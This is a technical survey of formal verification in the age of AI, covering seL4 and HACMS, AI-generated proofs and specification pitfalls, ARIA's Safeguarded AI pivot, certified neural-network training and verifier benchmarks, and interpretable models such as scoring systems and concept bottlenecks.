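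The developers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that prevents memory errors, and proved that the new software drops every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The red team could no longer break in remotely. In the next phase, both aircraft ran seL4, with the security-critical code in one compartment and Linux with the camera software in another. The red team began inside the Linux compartment with full administrator rights and destroyed the camera application, but could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. In 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the helicopter's safe operation. Gernot (2021), writing on the seL4 mailing list, reports that hackers at the DEF CON conference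 also failed to hack the quadcopter.

The rules of the exercise excluded physical access and hardware attacks, and the security claims did not cover radio jamming. seL4's proofs also leave out timing channels, through which a program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Most of the software on the vehicles remained unverified, and an informal argument connected the kernel's guarantees to the security of a whole aircraft. The red team's failures have the usual limits of test results, but they were a useful check on the assumptions behind the proofs.

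### Proofs at a dollar each

Most of the work on seL4 went into the proof, which is the part AI has changed the most. *A benchmark for vericoding* gives a baseline from September 2025. Given a formal specification, language models produced an accepted program and proof for 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

By autumn 2026, agents were completing entire benchmarks in Lean. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a Lean proof for every theorem in VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems in Rust. The median proof took an agent three minutes and cost about a dollar, and Lean's core program checked every proof. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), agents without special tools were tested on 100 software verification tasks from a benchmark of 500 and solved between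 93 and 100 of them.

Success rates on systems software are also high. *SeVerus* (2026) cites a rate of 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 849 proof tasks from open-source Verus projects, at an average of $13.65 a task. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* presents an AI system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark from seL4. AI might have saved a smaller share of the eleven person-years, because the remaining theorems may be the hardest and people had already worked out which theorems to prove. But agents can do some of that planning too. In the *SeVerus* experiments, when a project's helper lemmas were withheld, GPT-6 Sol usually succeeded by breaking the proof up in a different way. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, completed a sizeable proof about Turing machines with AI help, and dates the big improvement to the models of late 2025.

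*AutoSpec* tested eight coding agents and found that they were far from solving all of its benchmark and had particular trouble with problems involving graphs and matrices. Partial scores can mislead, because a specification without a proof may be one that the code violates. *Vero* (2026), which asks agents to build whole verified repositories, therefore counts a repository only if the agent proves every specification.

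### Getting the specification right

Most of these benchmarks supply the specification. If the AI also has to write it, "verified" can mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method for generating verified code with Claude Opus 4.7 on short Python tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had confirmed basic properties of those programs, such as that they finish, but not that they give the right answer.

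Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the 5.3% with any postcondition is a fairer figure. Postconditions were probably rare because the example in the method's prompt has none. About 93% of the attempts passed the basic tests, so most of the programs probably worked, but the evidence for that is the tests rather than the proofs.

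The same group's own system requires every component to have a postcondition tied to a specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs for simple Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 for part of VeriContest. Errors in translation or in the tests could explain some of these failures. A further check ran each VeriContest program's postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs to see whether it distinguished them. Of the 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the tests, only 535 (41%) also passed the benchmark's specification checks.

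The system succeeded in 7.8% of its 6,870 attempts at these problems, while agents that received the specifications proved every theorem. The specification accounts for only part of this gap, because the two experiments used different models and procedures, and about four-fifths of the system's attempts failed before the final check.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that turning what people want into checkable specifications is now the central problem for reliable AI-written code. Someone who asks for a function that removes duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] may want [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. Only the user can say which, so a specification can't be checked against any independent authority.

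Lahiri recommends testing the specification before anyone writes the program. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of corrupted outputs that it rejects. For example, a test of the sorting function might use the input [3, 1, 2], with the correct output [1, 2, 3] and the corrupted outputs [ ], [1, 2], [1, 2, 4] and [2, 1, 3]. The specification that requires only that the output be in order accepts the correct output but rejects only [2, 1, 3], so its completeness is 25%. The corrected specification rejects all four corrupted outputs, so its completeness is 100%.

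Experts make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements that two lists have in common. It required the result to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. Automated testing then showed that an empty list always satisfies it. The correct version requires an element to be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

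Users can also help to find such errors without reading logic. The TiCoder system generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and has the user pick the correct output. In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Both methods depend on examples, so they can miss cases, just as an audit can. But the examples test only a few lines of specification, and once those lines are right, the proof covers every input.

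### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, the British research agency, had planned to fund AI that could do much of this work. Its *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. One part would develop the mathematical tools, another would give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

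In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million part. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities ARIA meant to fund would soon arrive anyway. He had already concluded that he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools instead.

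ARIA also dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. According to an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was based on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which progress had since disproved. Ammann, who took over as programme director, considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and is focusing instead on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA now invites teams to use AI to build security-critical software with proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a red team attacks the results. This approach closely resembles HACMS, whose founder, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA.

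The results in Lean and Verus suggest that Dalrymple was right about proof-writing, since general-purpose agents achieved them. But the new plan protects against a different threat. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a verified firewall that would keep attackers who use AI out of infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It would not limit what a powerful AI does elsewhere, which the gatekeepers were meant to do.

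Donaldson's own ARIA project, Keystone, comes closer to the AI itself by aiming to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the model's weights define exactly which function it should compute. A proof would show that the software computes that function, but not that the model's answers are harmless.

### Labour, speed and missing specifications

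As with gatekeepers, a compute multiplier would leave out most of the disadvantages. Specifying and proving take labour, the programs run slower, and nobody can write a specification for some tasks. The figures below are some of those Fisher and colleagues collected for verified systems built before AI could help much.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Development time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
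| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 in total | 3 person-years | Compiled programs run 7% to 12% slower than with the standard compiler gcc at its first two optimisation levels |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 in total | Under 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of an unverified file system |
| CertiKOS, a hypervisor | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
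| RockSalt, a browser sandbox | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 person-years | Faster than Google's unverified checker |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 in total | 6 person-months | 24% overhead on ten websites |

Developers also change software after verifying it. According to Donaldson, adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. He expects AI to reduce this work because language models are increasingly good at repairing proofs. The price of a dollar per theorem supports his expectation, but it applies to contest problems with ready-made specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* leaves open how far the result applies to customers' code, for which someone must write the specifications from scratch.

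Certification can add to the work of producing verified software. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), June Andronick, head of the seL4 Foundation, describes a draft European security standard for operating systems that did not mention formal verification. Makers of a verified system would have had to produce weaker evidence in addition to their proof, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three additions that recognise proofs.

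Verified code isn't inherently slow. Fisher and colleagues explain that programmers usually speed up software by adding separate code for common cases. In verified software, each addition needs its own proof, so teams stop optimizing once the program is fast enough. If AI makes these proofs easier to produce, verified programs could become faster.

AI-written programs have a different problem with speed, because a specification that leaves out running time allows very slow solutions. The corrected sorting specification, for instance, permits a function that tries every possible order of the list until it finds a sorted one. For 20 different items, that could mean 2.4 × 10^18 orders. *P³* (2026) notes that agents sometimes satisfy specifications with exponential-time programs. *AxDafny* (2026) produced verified programs for 52 of 100 contest tasks of medium difficulty. Of these, 6 passed the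 contest's own tests, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory, although the translation from Dafny to Python may account for some of these failures. A developer can include a time limit in the specification, but the proof must then cover running time as well.

Requiring a proof also means some attempts produce nothing usable. The system Vempaty and colleagues built produced a fully verified program in 52% of its attempts at the simple Rust tasks and 22% of its attempts at the VeriContest problems. Better models should raise these rates, but they do not help where there is no precise property to prove. Fisher and colleagues observe that correctness is easy to state for a compiler, whose output must behave like its input, and much harder to state for a kernel. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would even mean for a machine-learning pipeline.

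Nobody has a formula for a good summary or the right dose of a painkiller. Developers can still verify the software around an AI system that does such tasks, as the HACMS teams did with the code around the camera application. On the infusion pump, they could prove that no other program can change the 10-unit limit, but the network that chooses the dose would still be opaque.

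## Training neural networks so that proofs about them are feasible

Even if nobody can understand how a network works, it is still a fixed calculation, so a verifier can sometimes prove facts about its outputs directly from the weights. The infusion pump doesn't need such a proof for its maximum dose, because the last line of code enforces that limit. But no such line can ensure that a slight error in a blood reading barely changes the dose, because that depends on how the network responds across a range of readings.

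Researchers have studied this kind of property most in image classifiers, where they call it local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image if it gives the correct label to that image and to every version in which no colour value has changed by more than a fixed amount. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common limit on the change is 2, written 2/255. A photo in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values and therefore up to 5^3072 such versions. That number has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody can test them all.

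### Why a safe network can be unprovable

The simplest verifiers use interval arithmetic. They start with a range of values for each input and compute a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. For example, if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then 3x + 1 lies between 0.7 and 1.3. Each range is certain to include every value the neuron could have, so the final range includes every output the network can produce from those inputs.

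The range may also contain many values the network can't produce. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic returns a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. The same thing happens in a network whenever two neurons depend on the same input and a later neuron subtracts one from the other.

This slack grows with depth. Suppose each layer takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs a + b and a − b. Two such layers give 2a and 2b, so if both numbers start between −0.1 and 0.1, they are between −3.2 and 3.2 after ten layers. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at every layer instead of every second layer, and ends with −102.4 to 102.4. If the output must stay below 10, interval arithmetic can't prove that this network is safe, even though it is.

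Better verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs by bounding it above and below with straight-line functions of them, so x − x cancels to 0. These bounds lose precision at any neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative, because the network replaces negative sums with zero and a straight line can't match the resulting bend. The verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case for each sign and bounds each case separately. This eventually gives an exact answer, but 100 such neurons can produce 2^100 cases, and no known method is fast for every network.

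*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network that withstood a standard set of attacks, with changes of up to 2/255, on 73% of the test images. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. The attacks may have missed some weaknesses, but De Palma attributes the verifier's failures mainly to how long proofs about such networks take.

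### Training for tight bounds

Certified training makes proofs easier by running a simple verifier during training. The original method, interval bound propagation (IBP), dates from 2018. For each training image, it computes an interval for the score of every class. It then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each other class. For example, if a cat image's score for "cat" lies between 2 and 5 and its score for "dog" lies between 1 and 3, the loss uses 2 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". This counts as a mistake, even if "cat" always scores higher in reality. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class's interval lies entirely above the others, which proves that the network always gives that class the highest score for that image.

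The method differs from adversarial training, which produced the network in De Palma's example. Adversarial training searches for a harmful version of each image and trains on the worst one it finds. The true worst case lies between the two:

loss on the attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the intervals.

Lowering the left-hand side makes a network hard to attack but proves nothing, while lowering the right-hand side gives a proof but reduces accuracy. If each input to a neuron can vary by r in either direction, the interval for the neuron's sum extends in each direction by r times the sum of its weights' absolute values. IBP therefore penalises large weights and ignores the fact that some variations cancel out. For example, if a network tells cats from dogs by subtracting one feature from another, and both depend on the same pixels, IBP penalises it for errors it would never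 make. The network then has to learn a cruder method that intervals can bound tightly.

One would expect tighter bounds to solve this, but networks trained with them have usually done worse. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite the explanation that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the weights change, which makes training harder. Recent methods keep the intervals but rely on them less. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

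(1 − α) · (loss on the attack found) + α · (loss from the intervals),

where α sets the balance. SABR computes intervals only for a small region around the attack. Neither loss guarantees anything by itself, so the proof has to come from a slower verifier after training. AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues introduce, also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" of the same design.

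### The cost in accuracy

Image benchmarks give the best measurements of this loss of capability. For each certified network, the table below shows the percentage for ordinary accuracy on unaltered test images, followed by certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proved that the network gives the correct label under every allowed change. The last column comes from networks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in their report on *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The other figures come from Melis and colleagues, who took the IBP results from a 2025 benchmark that had retuned the old method.

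| Test images and allowed change | Adversarially trained teacher, ordinary accuracy | IBP | AD-CERT (2026) | Competition networks (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 of the brightness range | 99.4 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.9 / 94.0 | |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 83.5 / 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 57.2 / 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 46.8 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 41.2 / 27.8 |

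The loss of accuracy is negligible for digits and large for photographs. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the AD-CERT network is 9.5 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, and it labels another 14% of images correctly but without a proof. The teacher has essentially no certified accuracy, since the verifier failed on each of the first ten images tested.

The loss of accuracy is greater relative to ordinary training, because adversarial training also lowers accuracy. The teacher trained against changes of 2/255 reached 88.7%, and a network of the same design would presumably do at least as well with ordinary training. By that measure, the competition network for 8/255 loses more than 31 percentage points.

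Since IBP, networks trained for the smaller changes have gained 10 points in certified accuracy and 16 in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely changed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that progress there has stalled, and that some of the apparent progress elsewhere came from poor tuning of the older methods. They also found that researchers commonly choose their training settings using the test images. When they chose the settings using separate images, the results were always worse, so most published figures are probably somewhat too high. SortNet, a network whose design limits how far any output can move, does better at 8/255, with 40.4% certified and 54.8% ordinary accuracy.

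Verification can take a long time even after certified training. In one experiment by Kaulen and colleagues, verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced the total to 227 hours and left the measured trade-off unchanged. The problem is worse for larger networks. Ladner and colleagues list a wider version of the 2/255 network whose ordinary accuracy is nearly 2 points higher, at 85.4%, but whose certified accuracy is nearly 6 points lower, at 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of the images, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify.

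### What verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition covered much more than photographs. These are some of its networks, with the properties the 13 competing tools had to prove or refute.

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadcopter | 275 | The aircraft returns to a stable state |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the same class |
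| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The network gives suitable turning advice for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 |
| Predictor of power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | The settings break physical limits by no more than a tolerance |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes |
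| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. This rate is not a reliable guide to how the tool would do on an arbitrary network, because the people who submitted the questions chose the networks and the time limits. VGG-16 accounted for only 18 questions, and the designers of the vision transformers deliberately gave them very few layers, which left their accuracy at about 60% on CIFAR-10.

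These proofs also require more trust than the ones in Lean. A verifier typically returns a verdict without a certificate that a small program could check, and verifiers have bugs. The organisers counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. A team at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write the second-placed tool over two months. That tool had no recorded errors, but anyone who relies on it must trust a large program written by an AI. The organisers have a long-term goal of requiring tools to output checkable proofs, among other goals.

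### Certificates for controllers

A controller's output affects its next input, so a proof has to cover a long series of decisions. The proof that the drug in a patient's body never exceeds 50 units did this by showing that a patient who starts an hour at or below 50 also ends it at or below 50. A barrier function marks out a set of states, like this one, that the system never leaves once it is inside. Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles down. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) explains that this function resembles a measure of energy, and that if it always decreases, the system must approach a resting point.

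Suppose that a network sets the hourly dose and should keep the drug near 30 units in a patient who clears exactly 20% an hour. At 30 units the patient clears 6 units an hour, so the right dose is 6. Let e be the number of units above the target. Then

e after one hour = 0.8 · e + (dose − 6).

Now suppose that a verifier has proved that for every level from 20 to 40, the network's dose is within 1 unit of 6 − 0.3 · e. Substituting this gives

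|e| after one hour ≤ 0.5 · |e| + 1.

A level within 10 units of the target is within 6 an hour later, so it can never leave the range from 20 to 40. The function 10 − |e| therefore works as a barrier function. The size of the error, |e|, also works as a Lyapunov function while it is above 2, because the bound on the next hour's error is then smaller than the current error. A patient who starts 10 units off target is at most 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 units off after one, two, three and four hours. The verifier had to check only one property of a network with one input, and the rest of the proof is arithmetic.

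For a more complicated system, nobody can guess the right function, so developers train another network to be the certificate. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) trains a controller together with a barrier network and a Lyapunov-like network, using a loss that penalises violations of the required conditions. A low loss doesn't show that the conditions hold everywhere, so they have to be verified separately after training. Ammann suggests this approach for neural networks that control power grids, where proving stability directly may be infeasible.

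If chance affects the system, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a non-negative function whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. A gambler with £1 who plays only fair or unfavourable games, and never borrows, has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. Similarly, if the function is 0.01 at the start and at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

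The main drawback of learned certificates is that they suit only a narrow range of systems. A certificate must hold for every state in which the controller operates, and the set of states becomes unmanageable as the number of variables grows. Dividing the range of each of six variables into 100 parts gives a trillion combinations. One set of control tasks in the 2026 competition required this kind of proof, for systems with two to six variables.

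### Using a network's mechanism to shorten a proof

Robustness proofs treat the network as a list of operations and don't use what it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried using what a network has learned to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

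Running a model on all 64^4 (16.8 million) inputs takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact figure, which averaged 99.92%. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models solve the task. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much each position in the input contributes to the output. Here, increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 40 gets about 41 times as much as 37. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

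The order of the numbers hardly affects this mechanism, and a mixture of distracting numbers is no worse than the most distracting one. For a given largest number and last number, the proof therefore needs to consider only inputs in which a single third number fills the remaining places, which leaves at most 64^3 combinations. The proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%.

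Shortening the proof further weakened the guarantee much more. With about 2^21 operations, the best guarantee was 70.2%, and some variants guaranteed only 0.0003%. These proofs replace parts of the model with a simple pattern plus leftover noise. Nobody knows how the noise in one part relates to the noise in another, so the proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. This is the x − x problem again, except that the missing information is about the network's structure rather than its inputs.

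The method can also test whether an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that an accurate and simple account of a model should lead to a short proof with a good guarantee, so a long proof or a weak guarantee suggests that the account has left something out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied this to models that add numbers and keep the remainder. Earlier researchers had either left one kind of layer in these models unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input, which doesn't make the proof any shorter.

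In all this work, people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a procedure that could automate the proofs. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features. The proof then limits how far the real activations can be from that description. If a layer can magnify an existing error by at most K and the description adds a new error of at most δ, then

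error after the layer ≤ K · (error before the layer) + δ.

With K = 3 and δ = 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 295, which is too large to be useful for most purposes. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, the procedure also failed to give a meaningful limit for the whole model, though it did for some single layers. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalizing this when training the crosscoder raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how accurately the crosscoder described the model, so the limits could be improved.

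### The distance to large language models

VGG-16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters. Guide Labs' main language model, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion, or 58 times as many. The gap is wider among transformers, which are harder to verify than simpler image networks. The language model has about 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's vision transformers, and about a million times as many as the models for which Gross and colleagues proved good limits on accuracy. The difference in the number of possible inputs is even larger. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 6 × 10^18 inputs, compared with 16.8 million for the four numbers.

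The properties proved are even further from what text requires. Nearly all the proofs in this field assume that each input number lies in a known range and show that some output does too. This fits text poorly, as the competition's filter for chatbot questions shows. A separate, unverified language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and some automatically generated rewordings of it. Rewordings outside the box have no guarantee, and much of the box may not correspond to any sentence.

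Recent work on transformers proves other properties, but not that a model is harmless. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify statements about attention, for example that the same tokens still receive the most attention after a small change to the input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most verification of transformers has focused on resistance to small attacks, and instead proposes guaranteed limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Such limits are closer to what a chatbot developer needs, but someone must still define which outputs are unsafe.

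## Using transparent models for tables and images

A doctor can't learn from a proof about the network why a patient got 7 units, so developers often build a second model to explain the opaque one. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice should instead use inherently interpretable models, which need no separate explanation.

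Rudin's first objection is that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misleads people in the other 10%, and they can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different inputs. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may depend only on those.

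People are also more likely to make mistakes when using complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

### Why a simple model may be just as accurate

Many developers accept opaque models because they expect transparent ones to be less accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests.

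Rudin's explanation is that many different models fit the same data about equally well. Suppose the best model gets about 68% of 1,000 test cases right. That figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so a model that scores 67% may be just as good. All the models that perform close to the best one form what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

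Rudin offers this as a theory. She suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, and her reason is that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. This is evidence that good models vary, but they may all be complicated. The argument is also weaker when the pattern in the data is intricate and there are enough examples to learn it, since fewer simple models will perform nearly as well as the best model.

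### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system adds up whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. It gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for reaching a higher number of arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The listed risks follow the formula

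risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)).

A person released at 22 with 20 prior arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which means a risk of 88.1%. At 45, the same record would score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, or 50%. A judge can check this by hand and see that the score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS doesn't include it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

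An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose both the inputs and the points. It looks for whole numbers from −10 to 10 that minimise

average prediction loss + λ · (number of inputs used),

where a larger λ gives a shorter score. With 20 possible inputs there are about 3 × 10^26 combinations, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without trying them. Rudin reports that it finds the best or nearly the best score within minutes for a moderate number of inputs. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model is easier but tends to be less accurate.

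A small decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. The simplest kind is a list of rules. The CORELS algorithm produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS minimises the error rate plus λ for each rule, so with λ = 0.01 it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older algorithms choose one question at a time and may use 200 conditions when 5 would be enough.

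Additive models are more flexible. They learn one curve for each input and add up the values:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(debt) + …

Anyone can plot the curves and see, for example, that risk falls until age 50 and then rises. However, a sum of separate curves can't represent the risk from two drugs that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The designer can add a term for that pair, but each added term makes the model harder to read.

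### Accuracy on tables

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three CORELS rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This is a weak test of the trade-off, because experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of training it on data. Rudin also cites research in which transparent and standard machine-learning models predicted reoffending about equally well. In a 2018 competition to predict credit default, run by the credit-scoring company FICO, transparent and opaque models performed equally well, and an additive model that Rudin helped build won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team could read the models, which helped them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

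Opaque models for tables have improved since then. For years the usual choice was boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, are neural networks trained in advance on large collections of synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and a new row, they predict the row's label without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes them as opaque compared with traditional models for tables.

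The first row below comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), and the medical results come from *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026). A perfect score is 1.

| Data | XGBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 49 datasets | 0.828 | 0.854 |
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| Breast cancer | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
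| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

The differences for diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer are within the variation between runs, but XGBoost's lead on the intensive-care data exceeds it. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of 0.85 to 0.88 for tabular foundation models and 0.83 to 0.86 for boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets, so the tie in the FICO competition may no longer hold for credit.

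All these figures compare one opaque model with another, so they show only indirectly how much performance is lost by using a transparent model. A transparent model that matched XGBoost would be about 2.6 points behind TabPFN on average across 49 datasets, but ahead of it on intensive care data. A transparent model may not match XGBoost, so this has to be tested on each dataset.

Developers can also make part of a foundation model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the table. For example, if three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first two had complications, the predicted risk is 0.8. The resulting models performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A doctor can look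 up the three patients, but the network that computes how similar they are to the new patient is still opaque.

### Concept bottlenecks for images

A scoring system can't use the pixels of an X-ray directly, because a single pixel means nothing. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the task into two stages. First, a network turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur". This layer of scores is the concept bottleneck. A second, smaller model then predicts the label from those scores alone.

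Training uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from human annotations, and the label loss measures errors in the final prediction. Joint training minimises

label loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses).

A small λ lets the network change the concepts to suit the task. Developers can instead train the concept network first and then the second stage on its scores, or train the second stage independently on the true concepts.

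Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, which the model had to grade for arthritis from 0 to 3, and on photos of 200 bird species. With joint training, the typical error on the X-rays was 0.418, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. On the bird photos, the jointly trained model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model. Concepts reduced errors when the researchers paired each species with one type of background in training and then switched the backgrounds in the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of those photos wrong, and the joint model 48.2%.

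The bottleneck also lets a person correct the model. Suppose the second stage computes

severity = 0.5 + 0.8 · (bone spur) + 1.2 · (narrow joint),

and the scores are 0.9 and 0.5, which gives 1.82. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image sets its score to 0, and the severity falls to 1.1. In a simulation using recorded annotations, correcting two concepts cut the typical error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when λ was only 0.01, corrections made the X-ray model slightly worse.

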